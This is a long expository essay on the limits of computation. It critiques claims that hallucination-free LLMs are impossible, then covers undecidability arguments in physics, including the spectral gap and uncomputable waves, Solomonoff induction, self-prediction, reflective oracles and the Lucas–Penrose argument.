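Later papers present the diagonal theorem as a limit on the models people use. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) infer that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible" and that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". The first claim follows only if "hallucination-free" means right about every possible truth function without ever abstaining. The second doesn't follow, because errors measured against an invented truth function don't show how often a model is wrong about the real one. Their proof that each model errs infinitely often also contains a mistake. For the kth prompt, it contradicts the model numbered k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so it establishes only one error per model. The construction in the last row of the table above fixes this.

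Their argument from the halting problem is better, because whether a program halts is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on any model. A model that must answer "yes" or "no" to every halting question will be wrong infinitely often, but this limit doesn't apply to models that can abstain. Mohsin and colleagues object that refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness". It does, but an incomplete set of answers needn't contain a false one. They also claim that the impossibility extends to questions such as "Will this loop terminate?", but it applies only to the family of all such questions taken together.

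Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, extend the theorem to models that choose their outputs at random. Their truth function has to reject only one answer per model, the model's most probable answer to one prompt, so the theorem guarantees very little error. As an illustration, they suggest asking a model for a grammatical sentence it cannot generate, and they count refusal as a failure. Any sentence the model gave would be one it can generate, and therefore wrong, so refusing seems the sensible response.

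Shi and colleagues also claim that retrieval, in which a model looks up documents before answering, allows an "absolute escape" from these limits. They model retrieval as an oracle and define the truth as whatever the oracle answers, so a model that copies the oracle can't be wrong, but real documents can be mistaken or missing. Xu and colleagues say more cautiously that their theorem doesn't apply to models that receive extra information about f. But if the model consults only a fixed database, the model and database together are still a computable function, so the theorem applies to them.

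The most practical claim comes from Xu and colleagues, who call it a "direct corollary" that, without aids such as human control or a knowledge base, language models can't be used automatically for any safety-critical decision. The theorem doesn't support that rule, though there may be other good reasons for it. The theorem applies to every program that always answers, including one that only adds two numbers, because some truth function contradicts that program too. Engineers can still prove that the program adds correctly.

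## Undecidability in physics

Some physicists apply these theorems to nature. Faizal and colleagues, whose misstatement of Chaitin's theorem was discussed earlier, argue that no algorithm can account for all of physics. They say this makes the hypothesis that the universe is a computer simulation "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". If they are right, even an agent that knew every law of nature and could calculate without limit could not work out some physical facts.

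Their argument is about a future theory of quantum gravity, which would explain how space and time arise from something more basic. In outline:

1. A complete theory of physics would be a formal theory with finitely many axioms. It would be consistent and contain enough arithmetic for the calculations physicists need.
2. By Gödel's first theorem, some true sentences in the theory's language have no proof in the theory.
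3. Some of these sentences state physical facts, such as the exact microstate of a black hole (the detailed arrangement of its smallest constituents).
4. So no purely algorithmic theory accounts for every physical fact.
5. A simulation runs an algorithm, so it can reproduce only the facts that such a theory proves.
6. So the universe is not a simulation.

To fill the gap, Faizal and colleagues add a "truth predicate" to the theory, with axioms that no program can list. They suppose that nature realises this predicate, much as it realises the geometry in Einstein's theory of gravity.

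Step 2 depends on what "true" means. Faizal and colleagues define the true sentences as those that hold in the natural numbers. But their theory is supposed to have symbols for quantum states, fields and curvature, none of which the natural numbers contain. *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation* (2026), a blog essay, objects that this definition replaces truth about quantum gravity with truth about arithmetic. Gödel's theorem then yields an unprovable sentence about numbers. The theorem does not rule out a theory that leaves that sentence open and still settles every question about fields.

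Faizal and colleagues assert step 3 without translating an unprovable sentence into a statement about a black hole. A theory might also fail to imply a black hole's microstate for a more ordinary reason, unrelated to Gödel's theorems, such as the microstate's dependence on initial conditions. Newton's laws, for example, don't imply how many planets the Sun has, because that depends on how the solar system began.

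A better example for step 3 is a computer. Suppose that physics allows a computer with unlimited memory to run forever, and that someone programs it to search for a contradiction in the theory of everything. If the theory is consistent, the computer never stops, but as with the machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, the theory can't prove this truth about a physical object. The example supports step 4 if accounting for a fact means proving it, but it makes step 5 less plausible, because a simulation of the computer would also search forever and find nothing, reproducing the fact without proving it.

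### Running rules and proving theorems about them

Redden (2025) makes this objection in *Provability vs. Execution*, using John Conway's Game of Life. The game is played on an endless grid of squares, each alive or dead. At each step, a live square with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and all other squares die or stay dead. Patterns in the game can act as a universal computer, so no program can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Yet a program can find the state of any finite pattern after a million steps by applying the rules a million times.

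Redden concludes that undecidability would prevent a simulation of the universe only if some physical process's move from one state to the next depended on solving an undecidable problem. This is right, and it defeats step 5. Redden also claims that nobody can build such a process "due to the Church-Turing thesis". This claim is weaker because the original thesis doesn't cover physical processes, and the physical version is the claim in dispute.

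In *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, Khan (2026) welcomed the argument but asked for it to be made clear that the non-algorithmic element belongs to nature rather than to human minds. The original paper had drawn on J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued that human minds surpass machines. In *Reply to "Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything"*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) agreed. They wrote that unprovable truths exist in nature just as solutions of Einstein's equations do, and that reality either contains non-algorithmic structures or is inconsistent.

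The Game of Life is a counterexample to this choice. The truths about its patterns are consistent, and no program can list them all, but a very short program generates every step of the game. The reply doesn't discuss the difference between running rules and proving theorems about them.

Another critique, *The Meta-Theory of Everything and The Retreat into Mysticism* (2026), accepts that an algorithmic theory would be incomplete but objects that "non-algorithmic understanding" is undefined and that no experiment could probe it. It recommends that physicists live with undecidability and keep improving their approximations. That is sensible advice, but the essay concedes too much in allowing that black-hole microstates may be undecidable in principle, since nobody has given a reason to think so.

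Faizal and colleagues also claim empirical support from undecidable problems that physicists have already found. Only infinite families of questions can be undecidable, and an experiment examines particular systems. An experiment therefore cannot exhibit a property whose truth "provably eludes every recursive procedure", that is, every program, though they write as if it could. The theorems they cite are still genuine, and the best known is about the spectral gap.

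### The spectral gap

A quantum system's ground state is its state of lowest energy, and its spectral gap is the extra energy needed to reach the next level. Physicists want to know whether the gap persists as the system grows, because this determines much of how a material behaves at low temperatures.

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) considers L × L square grids of identical particles, with the same nearest-neighbour interactions everywhere. Three finite matrices describe such a system completely. The system is gapped if, for all large enough L, it has a single ground state and the gap between the ground state energy and the next energy level stays above some fixed positive number. It is gapless if, as L grows without limit, the energies just above the ground state fill a continuous range. Some systems are neither, but whether a system is gapped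 or gapless is undecidable even when it is guaranteed to be one or the other.

The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. It constructs a system for each whole number n that is gapped if a certain universal Turing machine halts on input n, and gapless if the machine runs forever. In simplified form:

1. The digits of n go into the strength of one interaction, as the binary digits of an angle. The number of states per particle is the same for every n.
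2. The interactions produce a ground state that encodes the whole history of a computation. The computation reads n from the angle and then runs the universal machine on it.
3. An additional interaction makes the halting state cost energy, so a computation that halts raises the energy of the ground state.
4. The energy cost of a single computation shrinks towards zero as the space for it grows. The interactions therefore also arrange the particles in a pattern that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes, with a copy of the computation along one edge of each. If the machine halts, the number of squares large enough to show it halting grows with the area of the grid, and so does the total cost.
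5. The last step combines this with a system known to be gapless and adds one extra state of energy 0. If the machine never halts, the continuous range of energies starts at the bottom and the whole system is gapless. If the machine halts, the growing cost pushes that range upwards and leaves the extra state alone at the bottom, with a gap of at least 1.

A program that decided which systems are gapped would also decide the halting problem. This undecidability result requires both an infinite family of systems and grids of unlimited size. For any one finite grid, a program can calculate the energies to any desired accuracy.

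However, a system in this family may look gapless on grids of increasing size L until, at some threshold, a gap of 1 appears. No computable function of n bounds the threshold, since such a bound would solve the halting problem. Physicists often simulate larger and larger systems and extrapolate the trend, but the theorem shows that no version of this method works for all systems. This limits what an agent can infer from finite samples, even when it knows the interactions exactly.

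The result also has a version about independence. For any consistent formal theory of mathematics, there are particular systems for which the theory proves neither that there is a gap nor that there isn't. Cubitt and colleagues write that their methods can't pinpoint these systems. But the construction seems to supply an example for ZF when n encodes the program that searches for a contradiction in ZF. That system is gapless exactly if ZF is consistent, and a consistent ZF can't prove its own consistency. Nobody has shown this kind of independence for any of the famous open questions about gaps, including the Yang–Mills mass gap problem, which concerns the theory behind the forces inside atomic nuclei.

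### Small changes and missing edges

Cubitt and colleagues describe their models as highly artificial. Each particle needs an enormous number of possible states, and the researchers didn't know whether the result would still hold if the interactions changed slightly.

The undecidability of the spectral gap is not always stable in one-dimensional chains. A 2020 paper by Johannes Bausch, Cubitt, Angelo Lucia and Perez-Garcia extended the undecidability theorem to chains, but Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, showed that the construction is fragile. Special markers divide the chain into segments, each holding a copy of the computation. Each marker raises the energy, and each segment lowers it by almost exactly the same amount. The tiny net reduction shrinks extremely fast as the segments get longer.

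Suppose every marker carries a fixed energy penalty ε. However small ε is, it outweighs the benefit for all segments above some critical length. The Turing machine's behavior on longer runs then doesn't affect the gap, so a program can decide the gap problem for the altered family by checking chains up to the critical length. The problem remains undecidable for the original family, but that undecidability depends on an exact cancellation that one would hardly expect in a real material. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia think a similarly simple change is unlikely to work on the two-dimensional construction, because its pattern of squares is much more rigid, but the question is open.

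The earlier theorems also concern finite systems with particular boundaries, and states at the edges can change the gap. In *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) defined the gap for an infinite system without edges and proved that the problem is still undecidable, even for chains. But they gave an algorithm whose upper bounds converge to the true gap. No algorithm produces convergent lower bounds for every system, and there is no general way to compute how close an upper bound is to the true gap.

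Suppose we know that the gap is either 0 or at least 1. If it is 0, the algorithm's upper bounds eventually fall below 1, which proves that the gap is 0. If it is at least 1, the algorithm runs forever without reaching an answer. Gaplessness is therefore semi-decidable under this assumption, just as halting is. The algorithm is also useful for individual systems. Xu and colleagues applied it to the kagome antiferromagnet, a much-studied model of a magnet, and proved that its gap is at most 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbouring particles. It is still unknown whether this model has a gap.

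These undecidability results give physics no power that programs lack. *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* calls it routine that a system's long-run behaviour can be uncomputable, because this happens in any physical system that can act as a Turing machine. The system's state at each time may still be computable from its initial state. Only a law that turned a computable state into an uncomputable one would be an obstacle to simulation.

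### An uncomputable wave

In *The wave equation with computable initial data*, Pour-El and Richards (1981) showed that the wave equation, the standard description of sound and similar waves, seems to be a law that can turn a computable state into an uncomputable one. They constructed a three-dimensional wave for which a program can compute the initial height at any point to any desired accuracy, but no program can do the same for the wave one unit of time later.

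A simplified example shows how this is possible. Take a wave that starts at rest and looks the same in every direction from a centre, and let f(r) be its initial height at distance r. The wave equation implies that the height at the centre at time 1 is f(1) + f′(1), where f′ is the slope of f. A very small ripple can have a steep slope, so we can hide information in the slopes. For each i, if the ith program halts on its own text after t steps, add the ripple

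2^(−i−t) sin(2^t (r − 1))

to f near r = 1, and let it fade out further away. The ripple is at most 2^(−i−t) high, but its slope at r = 1 is 2^(−i).

The starting heights f(r) are computable. A program can find f(r) to within about 2^(−k) by running the first k programs for k steps and ignoring everything else, because programs that halt later add only tiny ripples. But since f(1) is 0, the height of the wave at the centre at time 1 is f′(1), which is the sum of 2^(−i) over all the programs that halt. The ith binary digit of this sum is 1 exactly if the ith program halts, so no program can compute the height.

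In *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* (1999), Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong showed that the difficulty depends on how one represents the initial wave. If the data include slopes as well as heights, a program can calculate the later heights from them. In the example, the uncomputable number that later appears as a height, f′(1), is already among the initial slopes, so the initial wave is no longer computable in this representation.

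In *non-computable waves*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Weihrauch (2000) asked whether anyone could still use such a wave to compute something that a Turing machine can't. They would have to prepare the initial wave exactly, but measurements can guarantee only finitely many of its properties. Preparing a series of waves with increasingly accurate heights doesn't solve the problem. A ripple too small to detect can noticeably change the height at the centre, so the results needn't converge. If the slopes were increasingly accurate too, the results would converge to the right wave, but no program can work out which slopes to prepare. Weihrauch concluded that such a machine is very unlikely, even under highly idealised assumptions about measurement.

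According to *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (2022), no program can always tell from a wave's initial heights whether its height at a certain point and later time will be computable.

Important parts of quantum physics are computable. *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics* (Pratt, 2008) cites a 1983 proof by John Baez that the evolution of any number of particles under electrical forces is computable. The proof covers much of chemistry, but not gravity or the forces inside nuclei. *Physical computability theses* reviews possible counterexamples to the physical Church–Turing thesis from relativity and quantum mechanics, and concludes that the various forms of the thesis are all open empirical hypotheses.

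### What finite evidence can show

Even if nature contains an uncomputable process, an agent's record of it is always finite, and every finite record is the output of some program. The same record is also the beginning of infinitely many uncomputable sequences. So no finite amount of data can prove whether a law is computable. More computing power wouldn't help, because the data are consistent with both answers.

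Measuring a physical quantity more precisely doesn't get around undecidability, because a measurement gives only finitely many digits, and a program can print those. The forum post *Can somebody explain this to me?* describes the mistaken idea that if a quantity can have any real value, its value might be uncomputable, so measuring it might answer questions that no Turing machine can. The agent would also need some reason to think that the digits encode answers to halting questions rather than noise.

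An endless series of fair coin tosses is uncomputable with probability 1, because only countably many sequences are computable. If quantum events are truly random, nature produces uncomputable sequences. But a short program can describe the probabilities, and a computer with its own source of random bits can simulate the process, though those bits don't enable it to solve the halting problem.

Proof is also too high a standard for an empirical question. Physicists accept laws about all places and times on finite evidence, and they could come to accept an uncomputable law in the same way. The best evidence would probably be indirect. If a well-tested theory implied that a device could solve the halting problem, each successful test of the theory would give some reason to trust the device, even before anyone built it. An agent that assumed from the start that all laws are computable could not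 come to accept such a theory, however good the evidence for it.

### A box that answers halting questions

The computer engineer Wei Dai used a case like this against Solomonoff induction. In his example, someone claims that a black box solves the halting problem. The box has answered every question so far, and nobody has found a mistake. A person might reasonably begin to believe the claim. But the Solomonoff prior is a mixture of hypotheses that programs can generate, and "the box is always right" is not one of them. That hypothesis therefore has zero weight, and no number of correct answers can raise it.

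We can only partly test the box by checking its answers. Running a program can confirm only that it halts. A proof can sometimes confirm that a program doesn't halt, but the box would be most useful in the cases that nobody can prove.

Even if every answer from the box is right, some computable process would have given the same answers. Suppose the box has answered whether each of the first million programs on a list halts, and exactly h of them do. A program that contains the number h can run all million in parallel until h of them have stopped, then output that the rest never will. Writing h takes about 20 bits, and each doubling of the number of questions adds about one more.

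The first reply to Dai is that the regret bound applies because such short programs exist. If the box works through the list in order, the Solomonoff predictor's total loss on a million correct answers is at most a few dozen bits plus a constant for the fixed instructions. The predictor therefore predicts nearly all of the answers well, although it gives no weight to the true explanation. However, no actual agent could run this predictor.

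How well the Solomonoff predictor can predict the box's answers depends on the order of the questions. Someone could use the box to find the binary digits of Chaitin's Ω by asking whether a program's running total for Ω ever passes 1/2, then choosing each further question based on the last answer. Each answer gives a new digit, and no program much shorter than the list of digits can print it, so the predictor does hardly better on these questions than coin tossing.

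A second reply also covers this case, because the regret bound holds whatever produces the data. If people are computable, a person who believes the box is right can't predict its answers much better than the Solomonoff predictor can, because that belief doesn't reveal the box's answers about Ω. Whether people are computable is controversial.

Both replies are about predicting the next answer, so Dai's objection still applies to claims about the whole future. The Solomonoff prior gives probability zero to any particular uncomputable sequence. A reasoner who uses it therefore remains certain that the box will eventually make a mistake or stop answering, however confident the reasoner becomes about the next question. If a decision depended on the box never failing, that certainty could lead the reasoner to choose badly.

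Adding hypotheses that use a halting oracle would give the box a positive weight, but the same difficulty would arise for a box that answers questions at a higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

An actual agent could treat the box like any other instrument. It could keep a record of the answers it has checked, and rely on the box more as the record improves, without deciding whether the box is computable. But its evidence would come only from questions it can settle in some other way. A box that was right about all of those questions and wrong about some of the others would produce the same record as a box that was always right.

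## Predicting oneself, and whether minds exceed machines

An agent is part of the world it is trying to predict, and its forecasts can change what happens. Suppose a forecaster must write "on" or "off" on a card at noon to predict whether a lamp will be lit a minute later. A device reads the card and puts the lamp in the opposite state. The forecaster will be wrong whichever word it writes, even with complete knowledge of the lamp and unlimited computing power.

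The program D in the halting proof uses the same trick. But the lamp argument doesn't need an infinite family of cases, and it applies even to a forecaster with a halting oracle. The forecaster fails because putting either forecast on the card makes it false, even though the lamp's behavior is easy to compute. If the lamp matched the card instead, either forecast would be right. Likewise, someone who has resolved to do whatever she announces can easily predict herself.

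### Secrecy, outsiders and probabilities

If the forecaster keeps the card in a sealed envelope, the lamp can't react to it, and a correct forecast is possible again. But the envelope may not be enough if the device is a computer with a copy of the forecasting program and its data, because it can then work out the forecast itself. If the forecaster tries to simulate the device while the device is simulating the forecaster, neither may ever finish. But if the device stops simulating after one second and leaves the lamp off, a forecaster with more time can simulate the device up to that point and correctly write "off".

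An outside observer who sees the card can also predict the lamp, as long as the lamp doesn't react to the observer's forecast. Even a lamp that reads two cards can't contradict both if they disagree. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore on a related point about players who know each other's programs. He observed that a universal Turing machine can predict the other machines' behaviour, but can't do so perfectly while also taking part in the game.

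Whether announcing a probability helps depends on how the lamp responds to it. Suppose the lamp comes on whenever the announced probability of "on" is 1/2 or less, and stays off otherwise. A forecast of 1/2 is then wrong, because it always turns the lamp on. But if the lamp receives only a random verdict, which is "on" with probability p, and does the opposite, it will be lit with probability 1 − p, so a forecast of p = 1/2 is correct. More generally, if the probability of an event depends continuously on the announced forecast, at least one forecast is correct. Herbert Simon used this kind of reasoning in 1954 to argue that a published election forecast can be accurate even if voters react to it.

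### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, turned the contrary lamp into a general theorem about observation, prediction and memory. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device consists of two functions on U:

- The setup function X gives the way the device is configured in each history, including the question it has to answer.
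- The conclusion function Y gives its final answer, "yes" or "no".

The definition doesn't depend on how the device works, so it covers a telescope with an astronomer, a computer, or an oracle. A device infers a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ, some setup guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?". This means that in every history with that setup, Y is "yes" exactly when Γ = γ.

For every device, there is a yes/no quantity it can't infer, which is the opposite of its own conclusion. Wolpert describes a computer in a clockwork universe that must answer, at a given time, whether the universe will later be in a certain set of states. The set contains every state that develops from one in which the computer's display shows "no" at that time. If the display shows "yes", the universe will be outside the set, and if it shows "no", the universe will be inside it, so either answer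 is wrong even though nobody has built a device to contradict the computer. Wolpert concludes that, in a limited sense, Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to think that sufficient knowledge of the present would make the future of such a universe perfectly predictable.

The main theorem concerns two devices, A and B, that are "distinguishable", meaning that any setup of A can occur together with any setup of B. No two distinguishable devices can infer each other's conclusions. The proof is short:

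1. If A infers B's conclusion, A has a setup for the question "Does B conclude 'yes'?". With this setup, A's conclusion always matches B's.
2. If B infers A's conclusion, B has a setup for the question "Does A conclude 'no'?". With this setup, B's conclusion is always the opposite of A's.
3. Since the devices are distinguishable, some possible history contains both setups. In that history, the two conclusions would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

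One of the devices may still infer the other.

The theorem depends heavily on the definition of inference. If each device only had to answer "Does the other conclude 'yes'?", two devices that always agreed would both succeed. Wolpert requires more because someone who has observed a result can answer any yes/no question about it. This is reasonable, but the definition also requires the answer to appear in the conclusion Y, which may be what the question is about. Someone who has to answer "yes" or "no" to "Will you answer 'no'?" can't answer correctly, even if she has decided to say "yes" and so knows what she will say. Wolpert notes that the device fails even if its input contains the correct answer. So an agent can know something and still fail to infer it in this sense.

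The definition also requires a guarantee for every question about Γ. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) points out that a device can easily be right about one value, just as for any given output there is a Turing machine that prints it. The theorem doesn't prevent two devices from usually predicting each other correctly, although Wolpert has separate results about probabilistic devices.

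### Forecasts that allow for their own effects

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If each could predict the other, the losing player could always win by switching its choice. If each tries to run the other's code, neither finishes. Halting oracles don't help, because each player would then have to predict a machine that has an oracle too.

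Fallenstein and colleagues replaced the halting oracle with a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions of the form "Is the probability that machine M outputs 1 greater than p?". M may toss coins and query the same oracle. If M always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must answer "yes" when the probability is above p and "no" when it is below p. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

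Let M be a contrary machine, which queries the oracle about whether M's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2. M outputs 0 if the oracle returns "yes" and 1 if it returns "no". If the oracle returns "yes" with probability a, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

- If 1 − a were above 1/2, the oracle would have to say "yes" every time. Then a would be 1 and M would never output 1.
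- If 1 − a were below 1/2, the oracle would have to say "no" every time. Then a would be 0 and M would always output 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so a must be 1/2. M then outputs 0 and 1 equally often, so a forecast of 1/2 is correct. M can't contradict this forecast because it receives only a random "yes" or "no". It can narrow down a probability by asking about different values of p, but it can't confirm that the probability is exactly 1/2.

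By a fixed-point theorem, a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently, much as a continuous response guarantees a correct forecast for the lamp. An agent with two possible actions can then choose by asking the oracle which action has the higher expected utility. In matching pennies, both players then choose heads half the time. More generally, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

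### Agents that learn about one another

These agents know what game they are playing and who the other players are. An agent that has to learn how the others behave needs a prior that gives their actual strategies positive probability, which game theorists call a "grain of truth". It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of agents who are uncertain which strategies in the class the others use.

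*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. One class of strategies cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever an agent believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the class. If tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added to the class, some best responses fall outside it.

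Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses of agents with beliefs about the class. The environments that machines with the oracle can generate include a mixture of all these environments. If a machine might run forever, the oracle reassigns the probability that it never halts to actual outputs, so every machine's output probabilities sum to one.

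This avoids the difficulty that Putnam found for computable predictors. Suppose an environment queries the oracle about whether the mixture gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, and then outputs the less likely bit. This environment belongs to the class, so the mixture learns it. Since the less likely bit is certain to appear whenever the mixture's probability is not exactly 1/2, the mixture can learn the environment only if its forecasts eventually stay at 1/2 and the bits become more and more like fair coin tosses.

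Learning to predict other agents doesn't ensure that an agent plays well. Leike and colleagues imagine two agents that don't know they are playing matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always chooses heads, so the first wins two-thirds of the rounds. The loser could do better, but its prior leaves it almost certain that any change would end its rewards forever, so it never tries one. Thompson sampling solves this problem by having the agent occasionally pick a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and act for a while as if it were true. If all the agents do this, the probability that each agent's strategy is nearly a best response approaches 1.

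Some reflective oracles are limit computable. A program can search through finite tables of approximate answers, backtracking whenever a table proves inconsistent, and its answers converge to those of a reflective oracle. So reflective oracles can't in general be used to solve the halting problem.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, corrected and extended this work. They write that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove the solution for Bayesian agents who know which game they are playing, and they supply that solution. They also construct limit-computable reflective oracles for machines with more than two possible outputs. Finally, they consider an agent that is uncertain about its own future behaviour. It predicts its later actions as if they were someone else's, and chooses the current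 action with the highest expected reward given those predictions. With a reflective oracle, the agent's actual strategy is among those it considers possible.

Because these strategies are only limit computable, the results don't provide a program that plays perfectly. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. The assumption matters because different oracles can select different equilibria. For example, two drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they may collide if they rely on different oracles. The assumption is more plausible for a single agent that models both itself and its surroundings.

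### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines, and the mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. In outline:

1. Suppose a machine can produce exactly the statements of arithmetic that a human mathematician can establish. These statements are then the theorems of some formal theory F.
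2. By Gödel's theorem, there is a sentence G that is true exactly if F is consistent, and that F can't prove if it is consistent.
3. The mathematician understands Gödel's proof and can see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can establish something that the machine can't produce, contrary to the supposition. The same argument works for any machine.

Hilary Putnam objected to step 3 in 1960, in discussing an earlier version of the argument. Gödel's proof shows that *if* F is consistent, G is true. F can prove this conditional too, if it contains enough arithmetic. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. Many people are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but F is supposed to capture everything a mathematician could ever establish, and its axioms might fill a library. Experts can be wrong about even a short list of axioms. Gottlob Frege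 published a system for the foundations of arithmetic in which Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902.

Lucas might answer every machine by asserting its sentence G. But if a machine's theory is inconsistent, its G is false, and elementary arithmetic can refute it by checking the proof of a contradiction. Anyone who accepted both G and elementary arithmetic would then be inconsistent. Lucas would have to pick out the consistent theories first, and no program can do that for all theories. Assuming that he can do it already assumes that he surpasses machines. Stanisław Krajewski proves a general theorem that anyone who applies Lucas's method systematically is inconsistent, in an essay in Studia Semiotyczne's *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020).

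Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion in 1967, which leaves open whether a mathematician is a machine. If she is, she can't prove both that a certain program produces all her mathematical results and that this program is consistent. She might read her own program without being able to recognise it as hers, or recognise it without being able to prove it consistent.

### Penrose's reply

Penrose replied that mathematicians' occasional mistakes don't matter, because mathematicians can correct them. His argument is about what they would accept as beyond doubt after careful reflection. In 1994 he also gave a new argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect F and find it consistent. Suppose I am F, and I know that whatever I establish beyond doubt is true. Then F's theorems are true. Let F′ be the theory containing everything that follows from those theorems and the assumption that I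 am F. Everything in F′ is also true, so F′ is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption that I am F, so F′ proves it, which is impossible for a consistent theory. Penrose concluded that I am not F.

This argument assumes knowledge of one's own reliability instead of knowledge about a program. David Chalmers objected in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. A sentence adapted from one that C. H. Whiteley used against Lucas in 1962 shows the problem. Let S be the sentence "Penrose will never establish S beyond doubt." If Penrose established S, it would be false. So if he knows that he never establishes falsehoods, he can conclude that he will never establish S. But that conclusion is S, so he has now established it.

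Gödel showed how to write a sentence similar to S in ordinary arithmetic when the sentence is about a formal theory. This is a reason not to dismiss S as defective, like "This sentence is false", and therefore not a mathematical statement. If Penrose's idea of establishing something beyond doubt is precise enough for his own argument, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be precise enough for S.

Roman Kossak writes in his preface to the same issue that, after a thorough analysis, logicians have rejected Lucas's and Penrose's arguments. Rejecting them doesn't show that the mind is a machine, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

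### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either no algorithm captures the human mathematical mind, or there are absolutely undecidable problems, meaning mathematical questions that no human could ever settle by proof. "Undecidable" here describes a single question, as "independent" does, but it isn't relative to a particular theory.

Suppose that everything people can prove in arithmetic is true, and that a program can list all of it. The statements on the list are then the theorems of some formal theory. That theory can't prove the true arithmetical sentence expressing its own consistency, and it can't refute the sentence either, because it proves no falsehoods. Since the theory contains everything people can prove, they can never prove or refute the sentence either. People can avoid such undecidable sentences only if no program can list everything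 they can prove.

Kossak says that Gödel believed both alternatives were true but saw no way to prove either one. Hao Wang, who recorded many conversations with Gödel, reported that Gödel did not believe absolutely undecidable problems exist. If so, Gödel would have accepted the other alternative, that the mind surpasses every machine. On either account, his reasons went beyond the incompleteness theorems.

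The disjunction also requires an idealised mathematician. Mathematicians will only ever write down finitely many proofs, and a program can print any finite list. To apply the theorem, we have to ask what people could prove with unlimited time and memory and no mistakes. It isn't clear that this question has a definite answer. Kashtan (2020), in *Diagonal Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, quotes Stewart Shapiro's conclusion that no plausible version of the claim that minds are machines is precise enough for the incompleteness theorems to undermine. Kashtan replies that defenders of the claim should want it to survive because it is true, even if vagueness would also protect it.

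### Self-knowledge in people and machines

People would still face these limits even if no ordinary program could match their minds. If they could consult a halting oracle, a machine with the same oracle could list everything they can prove. If everything on that list were true, then by the diagonal argument there would still be truths of arithmetic they couldn't prove. And a lamp that reads a forecaster's card and does the opposite makes the forecast wrong, whether the forecaster is a program, a person or an oracle.

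Krajewski thinks Gödel's theorems do imply that we can't prove our own consistency. For a machine that proves theorems in a fixed theory, this is Gödel's second theorem. For people, it depends on what counts as "our" mathematics. Even if we had a proof, it would do little to reassure a doubter, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the statement of its own consistency.

A mathematician or a machine can also gather other kinds of evidence by checking past results and looking for contradictions, and can become more confident when none turn up. Gödel allowed that people might one day empirically discover a machine that matches human mathematical intuition, although nobody could prove that it does. An outsider may also be able to prove what the reasoner can't. For example, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a principle that Peano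 arithmetic itself can't prove.

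## Computable and uncomputable preferences

An agent that predicts the world well still has to decide which future it wants. In *Computability, Definability, and Bounded Rationality*, the economists Richter and Wong assume that "I can't use a preference that I can't compute". If so, an uncomputable value function would be useless to any machine. But people use "value function" for three different things:

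- The utility of an outcome is a number that represents how good the outcome is.
- The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The choice function takes a decision problem and gives an action with the highest expected utility.

Expected utility can be uncomputable even when utility is computable, and the choice function can be uncomputable even when both are computable. Conversely, an agent can sometimes compute the expected utilities it needs even if no program computes the utility of every outcome.

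### A button to press some day

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski 2020) describes a simple utility function that no program computes. An agent that lives forever has a button. In slightly simplified form, a history has utility 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 otherwise. We can write a history as an endless string of bits, with a 1 for each day the agent presses the button.

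A program that computes this function may read any number of bits of the history, but it must print the utility, to any desired accuracy, after finitely many steps. Suppose such a program exists and is given the history 000... with a required accuracy of 1/4. It must print a number no greater than 1/4 after reading only finitely many bits, say none after the nth. If the next bit were a 1, the program would read the same bits and print the same number, but the utility would be 1. So no program computes the function.

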